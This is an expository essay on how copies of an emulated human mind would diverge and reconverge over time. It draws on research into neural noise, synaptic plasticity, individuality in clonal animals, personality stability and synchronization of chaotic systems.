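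People do not always give the same answer when they meet the same stimulus twice. In 2010, Peter Neri combined more than 400 measurements from 40 people who had judged sounds, moving dots, photographs of natural scenes and other stimuli. In each block of 100 trials, the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a shuffled order, and the participants did not notice. They gave the same answer both times on roughly three trials in four, compared with the half expected from random button-pressing.

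The participants were also right about three times in four. If chance alone had decided which trials they got wrong, their two passes would have agreed on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of trials. Actual agreement was higher because some patches were misleading, and people tended to make the same mistake on them both times. Two copies shown the same patches would share these mistakes.

A standard model makes this precise. On each trial, the impression that a person forms is

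impression = signal + external noise + internal noise.

External noise is in the stimulus, so it repeats exactly on the second pass. Internal noise arises in the person and is different each time. In 1988, Burgess and Colborne used a simple visual task to estimate that internal noise was about 0.75 times as large as external noise. Neri's average was higher, at 1.35, partly because his collection included more complicated tasks. Under this model, someone who is right 75% of the time would give the same answer on both passes in about 78% of trials at the lower ratio and about 70% at the higher one.

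Chin and Burge (2020), in *Predicting the Partition of Behavioral Variability in Speed Perception with Naturalistic Stimuli*, name three limits on human perception: variation in the stimuli, internal noise, and suboptimal processing by the brain. Only internal noise would make two copies judge the same stimulus differently. The copies would share any flaw in how they process speed, so that flaw would lead both to the same errors.

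Internal noise varies between people. Reynoso and colleagues found signs that it is higher in people with schizophrenia, and they mention evidence that it also changes with age. One person's copies could therefore begin to disagree with each other faster than another person's, even on the same hardware.

### Is BRANK a word?

Recognizing words is a more familiar task than judging faint patches of static. *How noisy is lexical decision?* (2012) examined a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. It used data from 39 Dutch speakers, who had each judged more than 28,000 strings in blocks of 500. Block 50 repeated block 1, several weeks later for most participants.

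People made the same choice on about 83% of trials. Agreement was 90% for strings that were not words but only 76% for words, mainly because of rare words. People were highly consistent on words that appear more than about ten times in a million, but their agreement was close to chance on the rarest words.

Response times were much less repeatable than choices. A person's first response time on an item explained only about 8% of the variation in their second response time, though another participant's times explained even less, about 2%. Two copies who gave the same answers would therefore still often give them at different moments. This could matter in a live conversation, where one copy might start speaking just before their conversation partner and the other just after.

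The study also produced an odd result about prediction. If every question were equally hard, her agreement rate would be a = p² + (1 − p)², as for two copies deciding independently, with p now the probability of her favoured answer. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With a = 0.83, p is about 0.91. A program that always gave her favoured answer would match her 91% of the time, while a perfect copy with its own private noise would match her only 83% of the time. A crude model of someone can therefore predict her choices better than a copy of her can, because the copy sometimes departs at random from her favoured answer.

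### Why copies might agree more often

A person who answers the same question twice has changed in between, just as an animal's alertness changes between repeated trials. In a study by Shub at Nottingham University, 15 adults compared the pitch of pure tones over four sessions, and their internal noise fell from 4.52 to 2.93 hertz with practice. Participants in the word study were 35 milliseconds faster and 5% more accurate the second time. Two copies asked a question just after duplication would be equally practised, so they should agree more often than a person does with her earlier self.

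Memory can have the opposite effect, because someone who recalls her last answer may repeat it to be consistent, whereas a copy would not know the other copy's answer. White and Burge (2024) reduced this problem by having three people each judge depth in 10,000 different pairs of images and then judge all 10,000 again.

Changes between sessions seem to matter less than one might expect. The passes were weeks apart in the word study and minutes apart in Neri's experiments, but the estimated noise was about the same once the researchers allowed for the words being easier than Neri's stimuli. The comparison extrapolates beyond most of the data and involves very different tasks, but it fits the idea that fast noise causes most of the disagreement. If so, two copies asked at once would do only a little better on hard questions than one person asked twice.

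### Gambles, clicks and slot machines

People are also inconsistent in choices that involve money. In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme reported an experiment in which 80 people chose between 100 pairs of gambles, then made the same choices again on another day. About a quarter of the choices changed. Such gambles are often close in value, so most of the reversals probably cost people little. But someone who is nearly indifferent between two mortgages might also choose differently on different days, and two copies of her might choose different mortgages.

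Later experiments have investigated where noise enters a decision. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013) played rats and people clicks on the left and right and had them choose the side with more. Because the researchers knew when every click occurred, they could fit a model that separated noise in registering each click from noise in keeping the running total. The running total was almost free of noise, and the errors came mostly from registering the clicks. Two copies would thus differ mainly because they heard the clicks slightly differently. The trials were short, though, so the result doesn't rule out the slow drift in memory that Boerlin and Denève's model predicts.

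In a study of learning by Findling, Wyart and colleagues (2019), participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines whose payouts changed over time. People often picked the machine that their past winnings suggested was worse. The researchers attributed more than half of these choices to random errors in how people updated their estimates of each machine's value. Earlier researchers had usually attributed such choices to curiosity about whether the worse machine had improved.

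Noise in learning can outlast the choice it affects. Suppose a copy updates its estimate v of a machine's value after each payout r by

v → v + k(r − v) + n,

where k is the learning rate and n is a random error. If copies A and B play the same machine and receive the same payout, r cancels when one subtracts B's estimate from A's, and the difference D between them changes by

D → (1 − k)D + (n_A − n_B).

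With k at 0.5, an existing difference halves with every shared payout, and about 3% of it is left after five. New errors keep adding to the difference, but it stays small. If the difference ever leads the copies to choose different machines, they receive different payouts, so r no longer cancels and they start learning from different evidence.

### How long a run of matching answers lasts

Even a high rate of agreement doesn't last through many questions. If two copies agree on each question with probability a, and the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on n in a row is aⁿ. For hard judgements with 75% agreement,

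0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

so they match on ten in a row about 6% of the time. With 99% agreement,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so they match on a hundred in a row about 37% of the time. On average, the first disagreement comes at the fourth question in the first case and at the hundredth in the second.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes a long run of matching answers less likely than the average agreement rate suggests. Suppose the copies face ten questions, nine with 99% agreement and one with 50%. If every question had the average rate of 94.1%, the copies would have a 54% chance of matching on all ten. Their actual chance is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%, because one hard question can end the run even when the others are easy.

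Speech gives the copies many chances to differ, since almost every sentence has several acceptable wordings. Suppose two copies are describing the same holiday at 150 words a minute, and each word has a 1% chance of being different. The first different word would come after about 40 seconds on average. Nobody has measured the real chance per word, which would be lower for a well-rehearsed anecdote and higher for a story told for the first time. Even when their words differed, both copies might well be telling the same story.

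### Patients who repeat their questions

Transient global amnesia looks like a natural version of rerunning a mind from a similar state. It is a sudden loss of the ability to form new memories that usually lasts several hours and, by definition, less than a day. Patients are typically middle-aged or older. They know who they are and can hold a conversation, but they forget it within minutes. Many repeatedly ask the same few questions, such as where they are, how they got there and what day it is. Their memory later returns, except for a gap covering the attack.

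Doctors have documented this repetition many times since Miller Fisher and Raymond Adams named the condition in 1964, and they use it to help recognise the condition. There is less evidence that patients repeat themselves word for word. The American radio programme *Radiolab* broadcast one family's recording of a woman whose conversation with her daughter repeated every couple of minutes, with the same questions and much the same reactions. But this is a single case, and people are more likely to share a recording like this than one in which the patient wandered onto other subjects. Relatives who describe an attack from memory may also remember the repetitions better than the differences.

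Repeated questions from a patient with amnesia are limited evidence about copies, because her state is not restored each time. She grows more tired and sometimes more anxious, and her memory gradually recovers. The repetition may also come from her surroundings, which stay the same, and from her relatives, who soon learn which answers calm her and repeat them. Different patients also ask very similar questions, because anyone in a hospital without knowing why would want an explanation. To learn what a shared starting state contributes, a researcher would have to compare one patient's successive loops with each other and with those of other patients in the same situation. If a patient's jokes and odd turns of phrase kept coming back while other patients used different ones, that would be good evidence that individual thoughts can recur from a similar state.

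The documented cases suggest that an urgent situation can produce the same thoughts repeatedly despite noise in the brain. Two copies who woke up in an unfamiliar virtual room would probably both ask within a minute or so whether they were the copy, though they might phrase it differently.

### Differences that fade and differences that branch

When two copies act differently, the difference can fade or branch. It fades if their later thoughts and circumstances are much the same regardless. If one copy declines an invitation with "I'm afraid I can't come" and the other with "Sorry, I can't make it", the host crosses the guest off the list either way. A difference branches if it leaves the copies with different information or options. If one accepts a job offer and the other declines, they will have different colleagues by the following month.

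The initial size of a difference between two copies is a poor guide to whether it will lead to further differences. The copies could argue opposite sides of a question for an hour, forget about it, and carry on much as before. But if one of them stopped to tie a shoelace and missed a train, she might end up talking to somebody the other never meets. Differences in wording can also lead to further differences, for example if both copies decline an invitation and the host takes offence at only one version of the refusal.

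A rough formula shows how long copies might go before a branch. If they face n choices a day, agree on each with probability a, and a fraction b of their disagreements branch, the average waiting time in days is

T = 1 / (n(1 − a)b).

If the copies each make 200 choices a day, agree on 95% of them, and branch after one disagreement in a thousand, T is 100 days. They would disagree about ten times a day, yet the chance of a branch in the first week would be only about 7%. All three inputs are guesses. The fraction b is the hardest to estimate, because people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

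The average also doesn't show how much depends on a few decisions. Suppose somebody copies a woman an hour before she has to answer a job offer, when there is a 70% chance that she will accept. If the copies decide independently, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one accepts and the other declines. If the copying had happened an hour after she replied, both copies would remember giving the same answer.

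## Different experiences, separate memories and changes of character

A spike that occurs in only one copy is over within a millisecond or two, but it can still matter years later if it alters something that lasts. Suppose two copies of an emulated woman, A and B, are on the same video call, and private noise makes A's attention wander for a few seconds. B hears a colleague belittle her work, and A misses it. By the evening B has a memory that A lacks. Over the next month B avoids the colleague, while A keeps chatting to him and hears about a vacancy in another department. A year later they have different jobs and friends, and neither knows why their lives diverged.

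Copies diverge in stages, each slower than the one before and harder to undo. Their neural activity differs within milliseconds, their memories within minutes or hours, their habits within weeks, and their character over years. Different work would be enough to start the process, even without an accident. If ten copies of a lawyer took ten different cases, they would have separate memories within hours.

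### Memories form within hours

A lasting memory requires lasting changes in synapses. According to Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, these changes begin when signals let calcium into the spine on which the synapse sits. An enzyme called CaMKII adds up the calcium signals over minutes to hours and helps trigger changes in the spine's structure. Many momentary differences in firing probably have no lasting effect, because later signals outweigh them.

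The copies' memories therefore differ almost from the start, but the difference is small compared with what they share. A year after a woman is copied on her fortieth birthday, the two copies share forty of their forty-one years. Learning also seems to involve few of the brain's synapses. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, cite an estimate that a mouse learning a new movement uses about 410,000 synapses in its motor cortex. A human skill that used a thousand times as many would involve about 0.0004% of the synapses in a brain with 100 trillion.

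That small fraction can have a large influence, because people rely heavily on recent memories. A year after duplication, two copies would give almost entirely different answers about what they did last week, what is worrying them or whom they need to phone. Forgetting would reduce the differences, because both copies would lose most of the detail of ordinary days. The lasting differences would come mainly from events that they kept thinking or talking about.

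### Synapses with the same history

Copies might also change in different ways while having the same experiences. Neuroscientists can study this indirectly because an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same cell, so they have nearly the same history. If history determines a synapse's size, which is a good guide to its strength, the two should be about the same size.

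Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories. They reconstructed a block of rat tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre across from electron microscope images and measured 287 complete spines. The largest had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. They found ten pairs in this block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The median coefficient of variation, a pair's standard deviation divided by its mean, was 0.083, so a typical pair differed by less than a fifth of its average volume. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 0.39.

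This match is surprising because synapses release vesicles at random. Bartol and colleagues suggest that a synapse averages its signals over time, and they calculated how many spikes it would need to reach the observed precision:

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²),

where p is the release probability and CV is 0.083. With p at 0.1, n is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second. With p at 0.5, it is about 145 spikes, or less than two and a half minutes. These are minimum times, since the calculation ignores every source of randomness except release.

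If synapses average like this, independent noise in vesicle release would have little lasting effect on copies that had the same experiences. Corresponding neurons would fire at different times, but about equally often, and their synapses would stay close in size. However, learning also depends on the order in which the two connected cells fire, which can differ even when spike counts match.

Dvorkin and Ziv grew rat cortical neurons in dishes and attached a fluorescent label to a protein whose amount reflects a synapse's size. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. That is about as much as synapses grow when researchers stimulate them to strengthen.

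Two synapses from the same axon onto the same dendrite did not grow and shrink together nearly as closely as one might expect. The correlation between their changes was 0.34 on average. Synapses from different axons onto the same neuron had a correlation as low as 0.06. Measurement error meant that even perfectly matched changes would have scored only 0.78, which Dvorkin and Ziv established by varying the brightness of the microscope's laser so that all the synapses seemed to change at once. They then divided up the causes of change:

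shared activity history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 ≈ 0.36

independent change at each synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 ≈ 0.56.

The remaining 8% or so came from processes affecting the whole cell. The paper's rounded figures, which allow for a second way of measuring correlation, are 40%, 50% and 10%. Synapses also kept changing when a drug silenced all the spikes in the network, though the average range fell to about 23%.

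If these figures apply to an emulation, two copies with identical experiences would share at most half of the causes of synaptic change. The correlation between the changes at corresponding synapses would then be about 0.5. If the changes in each copy have variance s², the difference between the copies has variance

2s²(1 − 0.5) = s².

So after two days, a synapse would typically differ between the copies by as much as it had changed in either of them.

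The two groups interpret the same data differently. Dvorkin and Ziv write that the 17 pairs from rat hippocampus differed in volume by a factor of about two on average, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly identical". Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few badly matched pairs can raise the average much more than the median. Both groups also cite the same reconstruction of mouse cortex. Bartol and colleagues point out that paired spines there were significantly more alike than expected by chance. Dvorkin and Ziv analysed 124 pairs from it and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the sizes of their synaptic contact areas. Both findings can be true, because a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large sample.

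The larger samples favour Dvorkin and Ziv, at least for the cortex. But their neurons were grown in a dish, where they tended to fire in synchronised bursts and lacked the chemical signals that mark important events in a living brain. Paired synapses may also differ in age, whereas corresponding synapses in two copies start at the same size.

### Why changing synapses need not change a person

*Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* describes cultured neurons in which most synapses changed considerably over hours and days, yet the overall distribution of synapse sizes stayed much the same. Large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow. This tendency would also limit how far a synapse in one copy could drift from its counterpart in the other.

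Some synapses disappear altogether. According to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, up to 15% of spines turn over each day in the sensory cortex of rodents, and 5% in the motor cortex. At a steady 5% a day, half of the original spines would be gone in two weeks. Rodents keep their skills much longer than that, so either the important spines last longer than average or skills don't depend on particular spines.

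Dvorkin and Ziv suggest that neurons often connect through several synapses, whose random changes partly cancel, and that memories may involve so many cells that individual changes hardly matter. The best evidence that some such protection exists is that people still know how to swim after ten years away from the water, although their synapses presumably fluctuate too.

An engineer could also decide how much spontaneous synaptic change an emulation should have. An emulation that updated its synapses only in response to activity would have none. If spontaneous change were included, copies could use the same random numbers to generate it by sharing a seed. Leaving out spontaneous change might have drawbacks. Dvorkin and Ziv cite work suggesting that random changes help a network explore different connections and handle new situations.

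### Forty mice in one enclosure

Experiments on genetically identical animals show how individuals come to behave differently over months. A 2013 study by Freund and colleagues, reprinted with notes for students in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, followed 40 inbred female mice. From the age of four weeks, the mice lived together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Three months is about 10 to 15 percent of a mouse's lifespan, according to Scientific American. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

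The researchers measured how widely each mouse ranged with a quantity they called roaming entropy. If pᵢ is the probability of finding a mouse at antenna i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The score is 0 for a mouse that never leaves one antenna and about 3 for one that spends equal time at all 20, so a mouse could run about all night in one corner and still score low.

The variance between mice rose 22-fold from the first 24-day period to the fourth, but the researchers were comparing running totals of each mouse's scores. If every mouse had kept exactly the same habits throughout, its total after four periods would have been four times its first score, and the variance would have been 16 times as large. Only the increase beyond 16-fold requires the mice to have become more different.

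Stronger evidence comes from how the differences developed. A mouse's early roaming did not reliably predict how its roaming changed later, although the result was close to statistical significance. Many of the later differences therefore seem to have been new. Two other studies avoid the problem of running totals. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* used average scores per night for 38 mice over 12 weeks, and the differences between animals still grew. Some mice kept roaming widely, while others got used to the enclosure and roamed less. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports that 18 mice in another large enclosure progressively diverged in how they used the space and how much time they spent alone.

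By the end of the 2013 experiment, mice that had explored more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a feedback loop, in which behaviour changes the brain and the changed brain alters behaviour. A small initial difference could grow through this loop even if all the animals had the same surroundings.

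*What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open whether neurons grown in adulthood help cause individuality. *New neurons flatten social hierarchies* offers some evidence that they do. Researchers housed 44 normal mice with 37 that grew hardly any new neurons as adults. Over 85 days, differences in roaming increased among the normal mice but not among the others. If human brains worked the same way, an emulation with a fixed set of neurons might develop less individuality than a living brain. But scientists still disagree about how many new neurons adult humans grow.

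The animals also differed in how they treated each other. In *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues (2015) watched the 12 most active and 12 least active of another 40 mice, kept in a parallel enclosure. In the final weeks, the least active mice explored and played by themselves nearly twice as often as the most active. The researchers tested dozens of behaviours without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance.

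Mice that share an enclosure still have different experiences. Two mice cannot sleep in the same spot at once, and each has different neighbours because it is not its own neighbour. Copies living together in one virtual town would also have different experiences. If two copies of a shy man met at a party, one would have to speak first, so the meeting would be different for each of them.

### Clonal fish raised alone

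The effects of company are easier to remove in fish. The Amazon molly is an all-female species whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf separated some newborns immediately and raised others in groups of four for seven or 28 days before separating them. At seven weeks, they tested each fish four times, once every other day, measuring how far it swam in five minutes.

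The share of variation that comes from consistent differences between individuals is called repeatability:

R = V_between / (V_between + V_within).

V_between is the variance between different fish, and V_within is the variance between repeated tests of the same fish. Among the fish isolated from birth, R was about 0.3, so consistent individual differences emerged without direct contact, though most of the variation came from the same fish behaving differently from day to day. Growing up with other fish had no detectable effect on R. Differences in body size could also have contributed to the differences in behaviour, but Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) report in *Author Correction* that their original analysis assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. With the correct sizes, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main findings held.

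Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, studied when the differences began. They put newborn mollies in separate, nearly identical compartments and photographed them every three seconds during the day for 70 days. They got complete records for 26 of the 40 fish. On the first day of life, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65. Neither a fish's body size nor its mother explained the differences. Fish that were faster in the first week also tended to be faster in the tenth, and the gaps between individuals widened over time.

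Longer experiments suggest that such differences have practical consequences. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2023) followed clonal fish for 280 days and counted 2,522 offspring from 152 broods. Individuals differed consistently in the number and size of young in their broods.

The results from the first day suggest that the fish had different brains despite their identical genes, perhaps because of random events before birth or differences in the eggs. Copies of an emulation would start with identical synapses, so the size of the differences among the fish probably overstates how fast copies with matching lives would diverge. The growth of those differences over time is more relevant, because copies would also acquire small differences within seconds. But the fish were young, and their brains were still developing.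 As they grew older, their behaviour better predicted what they would do several weeks later, which suggests that copies of an adult might diverge more slowly.

The experiments could also understate how different copies would become, because clonal fish in a bare tank have very few ways to live differently from one another. Copies of a person could move to different countries, marry different people or take up different religions.

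### Agents that start out exactly alike

Unlike animals, software agents can begin in identical states. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes a community of agents that conversed using a language model and were given no individual differences in advance. As they interacted, they came to differ in behaviour, emotions and personality type, and the differences varied with spatial scale. They also made up facts and hashtags, and used a wider range of words as these spread. These results reveal little about how fast copied minds would diverge. In most agents of this kind, the language model stays fixed and only each agent's accumulated text differs. Deleting that text would make the agents identical again, whereas a person's experiences change the brain itself. Language models also usually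 choose words partly at random, so some differences would appear even among agents that never met. A personality type may reflect an agent's latest conversation more than any lasting trait, and a number of messages between agents cannot be converted into months of human life.

### How far character could drift

None of these experiments measures human character, and the best guide to it is the stability of adult personality. Psychologists give people the same questionnaire several years apart and calculate the correlation between their scores on a trait such as extraversion. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. As an illustration, assume that the correlation after some years is 0.7.

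Let T be a woman's score when somebody copies her, on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The later scores of her copies are then

A = 0.7T + a

B = 0.7T + b,

where a and b are the changes that T does not predict. Since the population's variance stays at 1, a and b must each have a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the copies drift independently, the correlation between them is

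0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The variance among copies of one person would therefore be about half the variance in the population. Suppose the woman was more outgoing than 98% of people, two standard deviations above average, and somebody made 100 copies of her. Years later, about 97 of them would still be more outgoing than the average person, but only about 20 would be at least as outgoing as she had been. Two of her copies would typically differ by about one standard deviation, compared with 1.4 for two strangers.

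Two copies differ more from each other than either differs from the person who was copied, because both have changed since the duplication. If personality drifted at a steady rate, there would be twice as much drift between the copies as within either one, so two copies ten years after duplication would be about as similar as a person and herself twenty years earlier.

Measurement error is one of several reasons to expect the correlation between copies to be higher than 0.49. Someone who answers a questionnaire in a bad mood may get a different score even though her personality hasn't changed. If only 85% of the variation in scores reflects the real trait, a measured correlation of 0.7 implies a true correlation of 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. Squaring this gives a correlation of 0.68 between the copies' real traits, so the variance among copies of one person would be about a third of the population's.

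Some differences between people may also be permanent. Suppose half of the variance in a trait is permanent and the other half drifts. For the total correlation over time to be 0.7, the drifting half must have a correlation of 0.4 with its earlier value. Copies always share the permanent half, so the correlation between them is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.58.

Shared surroundings would also make the copies' changes similar. If a and b have a correlation of c, the correlation between the copies becomes

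0.49 + 0.51c.

With c at 0.3, it is about 0.64. Copies who kept the same friends and worked for the same firm might have a value like this. Those with very different lives might have a c near zero. They could drift faster than ordinary adults, since most people in personality studies change jobs or homes now and then but do not start working in a virtual world.

A personality questionnaire would be a poor way to recognise a copy after such a period. If the copies' scores had a correlation of 0.49 on each of five independent traits, about 22% of strangers would have a set of scores closer to A's than B's was. But a few questions about childhood would identify B, because nobody else would share A's past.

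The correlations above do not apply to opinions and values, which may change faster or slower than traits. A copy who spent a month reading arguments against her religion might lose her faith while her extraversion score stayed the same. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines people copying themselves to study philosophical questions from different angles. He expects copies with different expertise and experience to form different opinions, but does not estimate how long this would take.

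These periods are in the copies' own time, and an emulation could run much faster than a biological brain. At 100 times normal speed, ten years of experience would take about 37 days. Karnofsky suggests that somebody could send a sped-up copy to practise meditation for several years and then decide whether to try it. The sender might have lived only a few more weeks by the time the copy reported back. Only the copy would have had time to drift, so the correlation between their personalities would be close to 0.7 instead of 0.49.

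## What pulls copies back together: shared input, schedules and resets

Copies that have diverged can become more alike again. Receiving the same signals can make two copies' neural activity more similar within a fraction of a second, but it doesn't do the same for their memories. Whoever runs the copies can also remove every difference at once by restarting both from the same saved state, which erases everything they learned after that state was saved.

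### How a shared signal can shrink a difference

The two copies who played the same slot machine are the simplest case. Each shared payout, whatever its size, halved the difference between their estimates. Even when the rule is chaotic, a shared signal can bring copies closer by moving both to states where that rule shrinks differences.

Shintani and Umeno (2017), in *Conditional Lyapunov Exponent Criteria in terms of Ergodic Theory*, give an example with a single variable x, which changes at each step by

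x(t+1) = ½(x(t) − 1/x(t)) + s(t),

where s(t) is a signal from outside. Two copies with slightly different values of x receive the same s(t), which cancels out of the difference between them, as the payout did. The new difference is the old one multiplied by about

½(1 + 1/x²).

This factor is above 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, and below 1 everywhere else. With no signal, x spends half its time between −1 and 1, and small differences double at each step on average.

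Suppose the copies start at 0.5 and 0.6. Without a signal, the difference of 0.1 grows to 0.22, then 0.38, then 1.16. If both copies instead receive a signal of 4 at the first step and 3 at the second, the difference still grows to 0.22 at first. But the signal has moved the copies to 3.25 and 3.47, where the rule roughly halves differences, so the difference then falls to 0.12 and 0.06.

The conditional Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two systems grows or shrinks when both receive the same signal. If it is negative, the systems converge. For their example, Shintani and Umeno calculated it exactly:

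λ = 2 ln(√(ε² + 1) − ε + 1) − ln 2,

where ε is the strength of the signal, defined so that half of the signal's values are larger than ε in size. With no signal, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. It reaches zero at a strength of 1, and at a strength of 2 it is −0.27, so differences shrink by about 24% per step. The signal doesn't need a regular pattern. Shintani and Umeno found that chaotic and noisy signals work equally well if their values have the same distribution.

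On a computer, a difference that keeps shrinking can vanish completely. At an exponential rate of −0.27 per step, a difference of 1 falls below the sixteenth decimal place after about 140 steps. Once both copies round to the same number, they stay identical.

Rounding can also mislead researchers. Roy and Amritkar's *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes a dispute about the rule x → 4x(1 − x) with random noise added at each step. Maritan and Banavar found that two runs given the same noise merged if the noise was strong enough. Pikovsky then calculated that the exponent was positive and concluded that the runs had merged only because their values happened to come so close that they rounded to the same number. In a physical system, the slightest disturbance would have separated them again. Between software copies, the same accident would produce real lockstep, but it is likely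 only when the whole state is one or two numbers.

Systems with several variables can converge even if they share only some of them. In the 1990s, Pecora and Carroll copied part of a chaotic system and drove the copied part with a signal from the original, a method that *Bifurcations, Chaos, Controlling and Synchronization of Certain Nonlinear Oscillators* describes. It works for the equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a simplified model of the atmosphere. Two of the three are

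dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Suppose two copies of this pair start with different values of y and z but receive the same x. If u is the difference between their values of y, and v the difference between their values of z, then

du/dt = −u − xv

dv/dt = xu − (8/3)v.

The terms containing x cancel, so u² + v² changes at a rate of −2u² − (16/3)v². This rate is negative for any value of x, so the copies always converge, even though x, y and z keep varying chaotically.

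### Chaotic networks with the same input

Roy and Amritkar review a 1992 study in which Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster tested shared noise on a random network of simplified neurons. They ran two replicas from slightly different states and gave corresponding neurons the same noise. A gain set how steeply each neuron's output, which lay between −1 and 1, rose with its input. Without noise, the network was chaotic whenever the gain was above 1. Shared noise raised this limit. For strong noise, the limit was about 1.25 times the noise's standard deviation, so noise with a standard deviation of 4 prevented chaos up to a gain of about 5.

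Copies that use the same random seed would therefore avoid private noise, and the shared noise might also erase small differences between them, such as rounding errors, provided that every synapse kept receiving the same random number in both copies. But noise with a standard deviation of 4 is at least four times as strong as the signals that a neuron in this network typically receives from the others. The researchers concluded that noise suppresses chaos by impairing the flow of information between neurons, so a brain with that much noise could hardly think.

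Rhythmic input can suppress chaos at a much lower strength. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 units with connections strong enough to produce chaos. They drove every unit at the same frequency but with its own timing. A weak 4-hertz input left chaotic fluctuations on top of a rhythmic response, and an input five times as strong removed the chaos. At that strength, chaos disappeared for rhythms between about 3 and 7 hertz but persisted for slower and faster ones. Removing it at 20 hertz took an input more than twice as strong.

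Two copies of this network that started in different states should settle into the same rhythm. Syllables in ordinary speech arrive at roughly four or five a second, so two copies listening to the same speaker would receive input in the effective range. Rajan and colleagues expect real brains to keep some variability even then, because brains have sources of noise that the model lacks.

Other models suggest that the effect would be harder to achieve in a brain. In *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, Takasu and Aoyagi (2023) gave input to only some neurons and found that, below a critical fraction, even very strong input could not suppress the chaos. Most neurons in a human brain receive no direct input from the senses. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) reports that balanced networks largely cancel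 input that reaches all their neurons alike, so suppressing chaos with it takes a much stronger signal. A uniform flash of light would therefore be a poor way to bring two copies together, though a detailed picture, which sends different signals to different neurons, might work better.

The effect also fades when the input stops. Culp and Nicola (2024), in *Input Driven Synchronization of Chaotic Neural Networks*, used a common input to make all the neurons in one chaotic network follow the same course. After they switched the input off, the neurons stayed roughly together for a while, and then the chaos returned. They did not test copies of a network, but copies would probably separate in a similar way once a shared input ended.

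### Reliable spikes in a chaotic network

A network can be chaotic and still respond reliably to its input. In *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive*, Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown (2012) simulated a network of 1,000 spiking neurons and gave each neuron its own fluctuating signal. They ran the network from 30 random starting states, using the same signals each time. With weak signals, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative and all the runs converged to the same spikes. With stronger signals, the exponent was positive and the runs never fully converged, yet many spikes occurred at the same moment in all 30.

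Stronger input caused chaos in Lajoie and colleagues' network but suppressed it in Rajan and colleagues' because the two networks behave differently without input. Rajan and colleagues' network is chaotic by itself, while Lajoie and colleagues' falls silent, so a weak signal produces too little activity for its neurons to disturb each other much. Once Lajoie and colleagues' network had become chaotic, strengthening the signal further made its spikes gradually more reliable.

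The overall distance between two runs stayed fairly steady, but only a few neurons contributed much to it at any moment, and which ones did kept changing. Each neuron regularly returned to almost the same state in both runs. When the researchers gave a single neuron its usual signal but replaced the network's spikes with random ones, the chance that a spike would fail to recur in another run roughly doubled at moderate signal strengths. The connections between neurons therefore helped the signal to make responses reliable, as they did when Nolte and colleagues fed thalamic spikes into their simulated cortex.

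Complete convergence would be bad for a mind. If all of a brain's conditional exponents were negative, its activity would soon depend only on its recent input. Suppose one copy is silently counting backwards from a thousand and another is planning dinner when the same radio programme comes on. Under complete convergence, both would soon be thinking the same thing about the programme. People can ignore a radio, so it must not determine all of their brain activity.

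### Brain activity when a stimulus appears

Experimenters cannot copy a brain, but they can give one brain the same stimulus many times, starting from a different state each time. In 2010, Mark Churchland and colleagues compared recordings from seven areas of cortex in monkeys and cats. In all 14 data sets, neural activity varied less from trial to trial once a stimulus appeared, even when the average firing rate barely changed. If a stimulus makes one brain's activity more similar across trials, it should also make the activity of two diverged copies more similar.

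Researchers have since found the effect in people, using scalp electrodes. *The Magnitude of Trial-By-Trial Neural Variability Is Reproducible over Time* reports lower variability from about 150 to 400 milliseconds after a stimulus in all four of its experiments, and again when the researchers repeated them a year later.

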